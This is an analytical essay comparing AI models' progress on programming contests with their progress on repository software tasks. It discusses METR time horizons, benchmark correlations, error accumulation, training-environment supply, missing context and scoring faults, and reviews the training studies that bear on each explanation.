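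*How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, argues that a steady doubling follows almost automatically once METR assumes a logistic curve and adds mainly models that it expects to advance the frontier. This is a reason to doubt how regular the trend looks, but it matters less for a comparison, because the same assumption produced doubling times of 70 days for one set of tasks and 143 for another. Lewis (2026) raises an objection that does apply to comparisons, arguing in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees of temperature do. Going from 10 to 20 minutes on contest problems may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 10 to 20 minutes on bug fixes, and measuring both in human time doesn't show which.

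### Steeper curves on contest problems

METR also found that success rates fall faster with task length on LiveCodeBench than on its own tasks. It calculates that the two slopes would be equal only if hard LiveCodeBench problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones. Kwa estimates that they take five times as long, which implies a slope of roughly 1.4. At that slope, a model with a 100-minute horizon would solve 94% of 25-minute problems and 6% of 400-minute ones.

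When a test has a steeper success curve, the same change in a model's horizon changes its score more. Suppose a model's horizon rises from 20 to 80 minutes on both kinds of task. Its success rate on 40-minute tasks rises from 35% to 65% if the slope is 0.6, and from 20% to 80% if the slope is 1.4, which is twice the gain in percentage points. Contest scores can therefore rise faster than repository scores even when the horizons grow at the same rate. The assumed slope also affects horizon estimates. When METR assumed a slope of 0.6 for LiveCodeBench in a robustness check, o4-mini's high score implied a much longer horizon than it did with the fitted slope. Epoch AI likewise expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its scale that combines many benchmarks into one number.

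METR suspects that hard contest problems differ from easy ones in more than length. For one thing, people often fail to solve them. For some benchmarks, METR corrected for this by counting the total time people would spend if they tried one after another until somebody succeeded, but it made no such correction for LiveCodeBench. If everyone solved the 8-minute problems, only one person in eight solved the 40-minute ones, and failed attempts also lasted 40 minutes, a hard problem would count as 320 minutes, 40 times as long as an easy one. That would be enough to make the slopes equal. The correction would also lengthen models' horizons on contest problems, so the uncorrected times may hide a contest lead.

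### Whose time counts

Repository tasks have a similar problem, since a person who knows the codebase works much faster than someone new to it. Kwa and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on five issues from METR's private code, which the models could not have seen in training. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these issues as METR's own maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did.

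If an issue takes a maintainer 10 minutes and a contractor 100, a horizon of 39 minutes and a slope of 0.6 predict a 76% chance of success based on the maintainer's time and 31% based on the contractor's. If o1 then solved about a third of such issues, it would fall well short of what the maintainer expected but match the contractor's expectations. Five issues are too few to estimate the size of this effect, but it helps explain why engineers might see a gap that METR's scale does not show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a horizon as closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor can do than to a day's work by an experienced employee. Contest problems involve no such difference, because every contestant starts with the same problem statement and an empty file.

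Kwa and colleagues scored the messiness of their longer tasks using 16 features common in real work, such as unclear success criteria, a changing environment or irreversible mistakes. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and cleaner halves.

### Similar resolve rates with different contest ratings

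Individual models can be compared without estimating human time. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports results for the reasoning model R1 and several rivals on both Codeforces and SWE-bench Verified. The first six rows below come from that report's table, as reproduced by the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. The last five come from OpenAI's chart for its open gpt-oss models. "Tools" refers only to the contest test.

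| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 717 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 759 | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1134 | 42.0% |
| o1-mini | 1820 | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2029 | 49.2% |
| o1 | 2061 | 48.9% |
| o3-mini, no tools | 2073 | 49.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, tools | 2516 | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, tools | 2622 | 62.4% |
| o3, tools | 2706 | 69.1% |
| o4-mini, tools | 2719 | 68.1% |

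Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, R1 and o3-mini score within two percentage points of each other on Verified, but Claude's contest rating is more than 1,300 points below each of the other three. On a problem rated 1400, the rating formula gives Claude about a 2% chance of solving it and o1 about 98%. Claude is the most extreme case, but o1-mini also resolved about as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3 despite having a contest rating 686 points higher.

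Differences in how people compute ratings are too small to explain this. Quan and colleagues rated o1-mini at 1578, which is 242 points below DeepSeek's figure for the same model. Claude's Codeforces rating may exaggerate how weak it was at contest problems in general, because it solved 38.9% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, compared with 36.2% for V3. It was still far behind o1, which solved 63.4%.

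The choice of scaffold is a bigger worry. *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists the scores of Claude, V3 and R1 as results with Agentless, a scaffold that takes the model through fixed steps instead of letting it choose its next action. Using one scaffold makes the three scores comparable, but Agentless removes some of the decisions an agent normally makes. In the same list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 33.6% with SWE-agent and 53.0% with OpenHands. That difference of 19 points is larger than the 12 points between the best and worst of the first six models, so their order on Verified could change under another scaffold.

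Despite its high contest rating, R1 was weak at research engineering, though not at every agentic task. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that the model sometimes called functions incorrectly or made up their results. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, R1 performed about as well as GPT-4o and V3 and much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, although its contest rating was almost the same as o1's and nearly 1,300 points above GPT-4o's. On METR's general tasks, however, R1 had a time horizon of 35 minutes, between the 29 minutes for Claude and the 39 for o1 in Kwa and colleagues' table.

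In OpenAI's chart, models with higher contest ratings also resolve more repository tasks, except that o3 and o4-mini rank in opposite orders on the two tests. However, equal gains in rating don't correspond to equal gains in tasks resolved. For example, gpt-oss-20b had a contest rating of 2230 without tools, only 157 points above o3-mini's, but it resolved 11.4 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified.

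### General and specific strengths

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The correlation between the contest and repository columns is 0.03 for the first six models, but 0.80 without Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is 0.90 for the five models in OpenAI's chart and 0.78 for all eleven models. The two skills can therefore look unrelated or nearly the same, depending on which models are included.

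Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, so a shared subject made only a modest difference. Epoch AI also warns that wide time ranges raise these correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. This happens to a mild degree with the eleven models above. Most of the models in OpenAI's chart were newer than the first six and better at both tests, so adding them raises the overall correlation and makes Claude's reversal less visible, even though it is still there.

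Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores on which models differ most, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. For two tests with equal variance and a correlation of *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the total variance. For the ranks of the eleven models, that is 89%. The other 11% reflects how far each model's contest rank differs from its repository rank, and three quarters of it comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

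Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern in a much larger set of scores. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every main benchmark a positive weight, including 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. The second, which was only borderline significant, had positive weights for agentic tests, such as office work in a simulated company (0.42) and operating a desktop computer (0.35), and negative weights for video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest tier of a research mathematics test (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest, including GPT-5 and o4-mini, were all from OpenAI.

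This is only indirect evidence about contests and repositories. Neither SWE-bench Verified nor any programming contest is weighted heavily in the second component, and mathematics is at best related to contest programming. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which probably makes the data look more orderly than they are. Later results are similar, however. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude, including recent ones, did better on software engineering than their general index would predict. The deficit in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index.

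Analyses disagree on the number of components. Epoch AI found two, but the *ADELE technical blog* notes that earlier analyses found one or three. It attributes the disagreement to the changing population of models and the narrow choice of benchmarks, which in Epoch AI's case mostly tested reasoning and mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which treats 39 models as if they were people taking 14 tests, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has.

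A high correlation does not rule out a gap between contest and repository scores, because the correlation would be perfect even if every model scored exactly 40 points lower on repository tasks. Epoch AI's index would not show such a gap either, since it measures how hard tasks are for the average model, not for people. A low correlation does show that models can be strong at one kind of work without being equally strong at the other, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

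Correlations also don't explain why the scores usually rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI counts Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics. If the contingent view is right, making a model better at contests would do little for its repository work unless developers also trained it on that work. Telling the two worlds apart would require training a model on one kind of task alone and testing it on the other.

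## Theories of why repository work lagged

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on repository tasks and poorly on contests, but the reasoning models that followed it had more striking results on contests than on repository tasks. Researchers have variously attributed this to the models and their training, the task statements, human intuitions about difficulty, and the scoring. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they predict different results from the same experiment.

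### Errors that add up

An agent working in a repository makes a chain of decisions, and one bad decision can spoil the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the agent never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting through *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, that chance is 82% over 20 steps and 13% over 200. The runs Anthropic described took from 12 steps to more than 100, so at this reliability the chance of success would be 89% for the shortest runs and 37% or less for the longest.

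Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, expressed the same idea in human working time. His model assumes that an agent has a constant risk of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, and *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has a half-life of about 69 steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR measured. Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence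 that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

The formula alone predicts equal success rates on a contest problem and a bug fix that take a person equally long. It predicts a gap only if the risk of failure per minute is higher in repositories. That is plausible because a contest system can discard a bad program and start again from the original problem statement, while an agent partway through a repair is still working with its earlier mistakes, such as a misread file or a misplaced edit.

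Agents can also notice and repair their errors, though. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step repairs nine errors out of ten, its chance of completing a 200-step task rises from 13% to 82%. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs, they found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, *k*, to the curve:

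$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

With *k* = 1 the risk of failure is constant, and with *k* below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates cluster around 0.6 for AI agents and are about 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, the chance of success is 6% with constant risk, 20% with the agents' value and 31% with the human value. On a task a quarter as long as the horizon, the chances are 84%, 74% and 66% respectively. So people's success rates seem to fall less than agents' on very long tasks, perhaps because people correct themselves more. Alternatively, the human figures may reflect a mix of people of different ability, as Ord pointed out in 2025.

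Mixing tasks of different difficulty can likewise make an agent's risk of failure appear to fall over time, even if the risk is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 160 minutes. The average success rate is then 36% at 80 minutes and 25% at 160, whereas a single constant risk that gave 36% at 80 minutes would give 13% at 160. The risk appears to fall only because the agent has already failed most of the harder tasks. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a success curve like METR's can never rule out a risk that rises during each task, however precise the data.

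Repeated runs of the same tasks give more information than the overall success rate. A model that succeeds on half of all tasks of some length may have an even chance on each, so that two runs both succeed 25% of the time, or it may always solve the same half, so that both succeed 50% of the time. In Zhao's model, strong agreement between runs points to a risk of failure that rises during the task. The runs of five frontier models in METR's older data agree that strongly, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao adds that agreement between runs could also mean that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty, and that settling the question would require running the same task at several lengths.

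*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment, with 10,664 runs on tasks of varying length, though not software tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a constant half-life, meaning that success fell by a fixed proportion per unit of length. In the others, strong models stayed near perfect up to some critical length and then failed. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model, so a half-life measured on one kind of work may be a poor guide to performance on another.

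If agents completed long, exactly specified programs about as reliably as short ones, accumulated error could not be the main cause of the gap.

### The supply of practice

Reinforcement learning needs huge numbers of attempts that can each be graded reliably, which is far easier to arrange with contest problems than with repository tasks. For a repository task, someone must first build an environment, a working copy of the project with tests that accept good solutions and reject bad ones. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) attributes much of the recent progress of software agents to reinforcement learning, and says that a shortage of such environments limits this training. Existing collections are often small or limited to a few popular programming languages.

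Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025) predicted that the shortage would soon become a severe bottleneck. Mechanize builds training environments for AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but others without that interest have made similar points. METR points out that scoring an attempt at a benchmark task usually takes few resources, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning to improve their models' results. Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), notes that as tasks get longer, an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. He was writing about agents that operate a computer's screen, but the same delay affects long coding tasks.

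Weak models also learn slowly from hard tasks. Many training methods have the model attempt a task several times and reinforce whatever distinguishes the better attempts from the worse ones. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. A model with a 2% chance of solving each task, roughly Claude 2's level on SWE-bench in 2023, fails eight out of eight attempts 85% of the time. At a 40% chance, this happens less than 2% of the time. Repository training therefore becomes more productive once a model is fairly good, which might help explain why scores on SWE-bench Verified started so low and then rose so fast.

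Even a clear verdict is less useful after a long run, because when a 100-step attempt fails, the verdict does not show which step caused the failure. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, found the same complaint throughout. Researchers respond by scoring intermediate steps, but a model can then appear to improve without improving if the step scores used in training and in evaluation are based on the same wrong idea of progress.

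Training models directly on repository tasks improves their performance, which is consistent with the theory that they lagged because they lacked practice. For example, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that such training raised an open model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 39%.

The supply account has most difficulty explaining why models need so much practice of exactly the right kind. Patel objects in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that people don't rehearse every piece of software before they use it. On that view, the shortage of environments matters because models carry too little over from one kind of work to another. The code-repair models in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) failed to generalise even from one environment to another. More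 environments would still raise scores, but mostly on work that resembles them. It would be strong evidence against the supply account if developers trained a model on a large and varied stock of repositories and it got no better on unfamiliar projects.

### What the issue leaves out

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded Mechanize, told Patel in 2025 that much real coding involves working in a very large codebase from vague instructions. Test designers remove this difficulty because they need compact tasks with clear measures of success. The hidden tests in repository tasks restore some of it. In the Sphinx example, SWE-Llama's patch failed a test of a case that the issue never mentioned but that a Sphinx maintainer would almost certainly have known to handle.

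This explanation contains two claims. The first is that task statements omit requirements, in which case writing them down should help any model immediately. The second is that models cannot build up such knowledge as an employee does. Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve gradually with practice, whereas a model starts each session with the abilities it had on release. He says that after Claude Code compressed a long session into a summary, it often reversed an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued similarly that models lack continual learning in an interview with Patel in October 2025. Two months later, the Dwarkesh Podcast published Patel's guess that human-level learning on the job might take another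 five to ten years.

METR's comparison of maintainers with outside contractors fits this account well. The contractors were as new to the code as the models, and their times, rather than the maintainers', predicted how well the models did. On the five issues compared, missing context could explain the models' whole shortfall against maintainers. Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to search for relevant information.

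Models' inability to learn on the job cannot fully explain the lag, however. A reader replied under Patel's essay that AI systems in mid-2025 did worse at autonomous software engineering than people who had only three hours for the task. Those people also had little time to learn about the project, so the reader attributed the difference to models being bad agents or confused. Models have improved a great deal since, but the comparison would be worth repeating wherever a model still does worse than a newcomer. Patel himself makes a partial exception for software, expecting written summaries to be a poor substitute for experience mainly in other fields, because software engineering is largely text. A repository's code, tests and history record many of its conventions, and an agent can read them.

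SWE-Bench Pro provides some evidence against the simpler claim that repository work lagged because task descriptions omitted requirements. Its tasks include written requirements, yet GPT-5 resolved only 23.3% of them at launch. However, the tasks were also larger and each run had tight limits, which may also have lowered the score. A cleaner test would give the same agents the same tasks with and without a full statement of what the project expects. If their scores barely changed, missing requirements could not be the main cause.

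### Rare among people, easy for machines

Perhaps the gap is surprising only because people misjudge which of the two kinds of work is hard. Someone who wins programming contests is almost always a capable programmer in other ways too, and companies hire junior engineers partly on contest results. Erdil told Patel that contest skill is impressive "in the human distribution". A machine can have it without the ordinary abilities that people take for granted in each other. Tamay Besiroglu, another founder of Mechanize, added in the same interview that o3-mini with high reasoning effort, then the strongest model at contests, was not the one that helped people most with their code.

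The idea comes from Moravec's paradox, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's observation that computers do well at checkers and intelligence tests but struggle to match a one-year-old's perception and movement. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that natural selection has had a long time to improve old skills that matter for survival, such as seeing and walking. Almost everyone is now very good at them, so people differ little. These skills seem easy because we judge difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the average. Mathematics and chess are too recent for evolution to have improved people's ability much, and people differ enormously. Erdil concludes that, for equal training time, the larger the gap between the best people and the median person, the earlier machines should be expected to take over the task.

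A contest rating of 2700 means that very few people can match the model in contests, but it doesn't measure how much of an engineer's job the model can do.

It is much less clear that the theory explains why repository work lagged behind contests. Erdil lists software engineering among the jobs he expects machines to automate relatively early, because it is new in evolutionary terms, has abundant training data and shows large differences between typical and excellent practitioners. The theory explains the gap only if repository work draws more heavily on some evolutionarily old skill. In the interview, Erdil suggests one candidate, the pursuit of long-term goals, which he thinks animals already do well. Patel disagreed because he thinks the ability to make a plan and carry it out in a new environment sets humans apart from other animals, so he considers it a recent skill that machines should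 acquire quickly. The theory therefore predicts either a lasting gap or a brief one, depending on how old planning is thought to be.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* goes further and argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. People rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Among the remaining tasks, what is hard for one will seem easy for the other. The essay suggests that the real limit on machine reasoning may be the lack of an automatic way to check answers, which would make the Moravec argument an argument about training again.

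Within contests, problems that are harder for humans are generally harder for models too. On LiveCodeBench Pro, models' success rates fell steeply as the problems' difficulty ratings rose. The Moravec-type argument can therefore apply only between kinds of work. One could test it by having many engineers attempt the same repository tasks as the models. If the models failed the tasks that most engineers failed but completed the routine ones, the rarity of a skill among humans would be a better guide to model performance than Erdil supposes.

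### Faults in the scoring

A test suite can reject a correct change, and it can also accept a wrong one. If a model's changes are really correct in a share *s* of tasks, the tests reject a share *r* of correct changes and they accept a share *a* of wrong ones, the expected resolve rate is

$$s(1 - r) + (1 - s)a$$

If scoring rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is right 10% of the time scores 18%. Such errors make strong models look worse than they are and weak models look better. In 2023, when models resolved few repository tasks, scoring errors could therefore have hidden part of the gap between contest and repository performance. They exaggerate the gap only once models are good.

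OpenAI found that roughly 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, which supports the view that repository scores are too low. Chen and colleagues, citing earlier studies, say that a substantial share of reported SWE-bench successes reflect weak tests or leaked solutions, which would make scores too high. Contest systems have also often had more attempts than repository systems, which is another artefact of the comparison.

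Later scores limit how much faulty tests can explain. Muse Spark 1.1 resolved 61.5% of SWE-bench Pro, so at least that share of the tasks was passable, unless the model had memorised some of the solutions. Even if every other task were impossible, GPT-5's launch score of 23.3% would amount to only 38% of the passable tasks, and its later score of 41.8%, from longer runs, to 68%. GPT-5 solved eleven of twelve problems at the ICPC, so bad tests could explain a fair part of the difference, but not all of it. If a large gap remained after reviewers had repaired the tests and both kinds of system had the same number of attempts, it could not be mainly an artefact.

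### Predictions that differ

Long tasks with exact specifications best distinguish the effects of accumulated error from those of missing context, because they are long but not vague. Training experiments give the most direct evidence on whether the supply of practice explains the lag. The Moravec-type argument makes the least precise predictions, and its entries in the table rest on Erdil's view that pursuing long-term goals is an evolutionarily old skill and hard for machines.

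| Explanation | More repository training | Clearer instructions | Longer, exactly specified tasks | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated errors | Helps if agents make fewer errors or repair more | Little change | Success falls steadily with length | More faults in longer changes |
| Supply of practice | Large gains, including on new projects | Little change | Success where models have practised similar tasks | Faults in qualities that training never scored |
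| Missing context | Small gains on unfamiliar projects | Large gains | Success stays high | Passing changes break unwritten rules |
| Human rarity misleads | Slower gains than equal effort brings in contests | Little change | Failures in keeping to a goal | Mistakes that ordinary engineers rarely make |
| Scoring faults | Scores rise more than the quality of the work | Gains where tests demand unstated details | Little gap if the tests are sound | Reviewers often overturn the tests' verdicts |

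## Whether training on contests improves repository work

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it had trained with a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics and short programs but very little on software engineering. R1's Codeforces rating was 895 points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, but its score on SWE-bench Verified was only 7.2 percentage points higher. The DeepSeek-R1 report attributes the small gain to the lack of large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, where attempts take so long to evaluate that they slow down the whole training process.

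Those 7.2 points amount to 36 tasks out of 500. Contest practice may have produced them, in which case some skill carried over to repositories. But R1 also went through other training, including fine-tuning on written examples of many kinds, which could have had the same effect. Separating the effect of contest practice from that of other training requires models trained on one kind of task and tested on both.

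### What a repository attempt costs

Researchers usually package the environment for a repository task as a container, a sealed software installation that runs the same way on any machine. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues built 583,809 containers, at an average of 2.71 minutes each, and got 32,079 usable tasks, or about 49 minutes of building per usable task. The finished containers take up 26 TiB, nearly a gigabyte per task.

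Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, report that an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, took a median of 150 steps per repository task on the DeepSWE benchmark. After each step the model has to wait for a command to finish, and each attempt needs its own copy of the container. The amount of text is no longer the main difference between repository and contest attempts. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, allowed up to 255,000 tokens for one attempt at a contest problem, almost as many as Mehta and colleagues allowed for a repository task.

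Checking the result is slow too. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), checking a batch of 1,024 contest programs took 1,172 seconds, or 416 seconds when it could overlap with other work. To check a repository attempt, the system has to apply the patch, rebuild the project if the language is compiled, and run tests that may cover the entire codebase. According to Wang and colleagues, the difficulty of managing the many containers needed for this work had limited earlier training runs to about 10,000 distinct tasks.

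After all this, the model receives a single reward *R*, which training converts into a value *A* relative to the other attempts at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose four attempts earn 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The mean is 0.25, and the attempts get values of about −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the fourth attempt more likely, including any mistakes, and everything in the first two less likely, even if one of them contained a correct diagnosis of the bug. These wrongly rewarded or penalized steps tend to cancel out over many attempts, but training needs more attempts when each one is longer. Contest training now has the same problem. Ficek and colleagues suspect that very long attempts with only a final verdict limited the gains from their own reinforcement learning.

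### Producing environments automatically

The builders of the first repository sets configured each project by hand. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, argue that this confines such sets to a few well-known projects. Their automatic method yielded 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 repositories. SWE-rebench V2 extends the idea to 20 programming languages:

1. Collect pull requests by much the same criteria as SWE-bench, and split each one into the fix and the tests.
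2. Let an agent explore each repository, try to install it and run its tests, and correct its own scripts when something fails. Reuse the working scripts for every task from that repository.
3. Run the project's full test suite with and without the human fix, and apply SWE-bench's rule that at least one test must go from failing to passing.
4. Ask three language models whether the issue contains enough information to write the fix, and keep the task only if all three say yes.
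5. Repeat the runs three times and drop any task whose test results vary.
6. Label the remaining tasks with possible faults, such as tests that expect function names the issue never mentions.

Of 29.5 million pull requests, 8.6 million had tests, and about 806,000 of those were also linked to an issue. Only one in 920 of the original pull requests became a finished task. Installation is a large part of the problem, because a single attempt works for only about a fifth of repositories. On 103 tasks with a known correct installation, though, the best version of the agent reproduced it 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten. Badertdinov and colleagues made one attempt per repository to save computation, although at commercial prices the model calls for all 21,692 repositories would have cost only about $1,900. More spending could therefore relieve much of the shortage of environments.

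Whether the tasks are good enough for training is less certain. In a sample tested by Badertdinov and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the tasks without fault labels within three attempts, but only 4% of the tasks with them. Training on a faulty task can penalize a model for correct work. Developers can use the labels to leave such tasks out, but Badertdinov and colleagues did not train a model on the set, so how much this filtering helps is unknown. The method also excludes projects that do not fit into one container, such as systems with several services and an outside database.

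Other groups get around the shortage of real tasks. SWE-smith plants bugs in working code and has produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. Self-play SWE-RL trains a system to plant bugs and repair them, without human annotation. Meta's SWE-RL takes past changes from GitHub and rewards a model's patch for resembling the one a human wrote. This avoids running code and is fast, but it gives a low reward to a correct fix that looks different.

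### What repository practice achieves

In the 2025 DeepSWE training run (not the benchmark of the same name), Agentica and Together AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model by running real tests in containers and rewarding only success on the task. The model resolved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while a model of the same size trained on SWE-smith's tasks resolved 40.2%. Alibaba ran many evaluations at once to address the slowness that had deterred DeepSeek. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder in 20,000 parallel environments.

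Final scores like these do not show how much the training added. Mehta and colleagues give scores from before and after a single run. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, which has about a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks, all written by experts, and went through the set about once. The reward gave partial credit:

$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{new checks passed}}{\text{all new checks}} & \text{if every old test still passes} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

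An attempt that met 3 of 12 new requirements earned a reward of 0.25, but breaking any existing feature reduced the reward to zero, even if the attempt met all 12. Partial credit made it possible to compare attempts during training even when every attempt at a hard task failed. The command-line tasks had no old tests, so their reward was the share of checks passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
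|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The gain was smallest on SWE-bench Pro, even though its format is closest to that of the repository tasks used in training. The small gain may reflect the benchmark more than the training. If OpenAI is right that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, and those tasks are impossible to solve, a model starting at 60.1% could gain only about ten points, and this one gained nearly half of them.

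Some of the larger gains rest on very few tasks. On SWE-Marathon, a set of projects that take many hours, the number of tasks solved rose from one to five. Mehta and colleagues ran each benchmark once after training, and for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 they took the pre-training score from public results. In their own run on DeepSWE, the untrained model scored 26.5%, which would make the gain 16.9 points instead of 12.4. Together, the improvements are too large to be chance. However, Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which produced the training tasks and so has an interest in the result.

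Training mostly taught the model to finish tasks it could already nearly do. Before training, the median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of failed runs left all existing behaviour intact. The model would drop a requirement, test only the cases its code already handled, break something elsewhere, or check its work against an unverified assumption. After training, it avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved, and the median length of a DeepSWE run fell from 150 steps to 98.

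This helps explain why 1,700 tasks were enough. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that a model which already understands code and tools needs only a few good examples of agent work. Training on fewer than 1,000 quality-filtered recordings of agents at work raised the share of apps that compiled in ArkTS, an uncommon language, to 61.3%. An app that compiles may still do the wrong thing, so this measures less than a resolve rate does.

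The gains in Mehta and colleagues' run also carried over to two scaffolds that the model had never used in training. The run differed from the training of the code-repair models that had failed to generalise in that it started from a much larger model and used varied, hand-written tasks. Either difference could explain why this model generalised. The model improved on projects it had not trained on, which fits the view that models lagged on repository work because they had too little practice at it.

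None of this evidence includes a control group, meaning an otherwise identical model that received different training. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) comes closer by comparing a base model with models that had first practised repairing code in fixed steps. It then adapted all of them to agent work by training them on recordings of agents solving SWE-smith tasks. The models with the earlier practice did better on two unfamiliar repository benchmarks, especially when there were few recordings. Practice at repairing code in fixed steps therefore also helps with agent work, at least within repository tasks.

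### What contest practice achieves

NVIDIA has described an unusually complete contest training programme. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems from 16 families of competitions and from online contest sites, and packaged each with its tests and reference solutions. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write 1.2 million worked solutions, then used supervised fine-tuning to train NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Nano to imitate them. Next they applied reinforcement learning on 3,219 problems, because only about 4,000 had reliable tests and some of those took too long to check. Contest training takes fewer resources than repository training, but its supply of usable problems is also limited.

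During the contest, a procedure called GenCorrect runs for five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem, and GenCorrect submits ten that differ as much as possible from one another. It then gives the model the scores on the parts of the problem to guide the next round.

| Stage | IOI 2025, out of 600 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 130 | 16.9% | 17.6% |
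| After supervised fine-tuning | 280 | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| With GenCorrect | 468 | 9.4 of 12 problems | – |

The first three rows give the average result of a single attempt. The gold threshold at IOI 2025 was 438.3 points, so this model needed GenCorrect to reach it. Imitation contributed 150 points and reinforcement learning only 11, which is surprising because people often credit reinforcement learning with the rise of contest scores.

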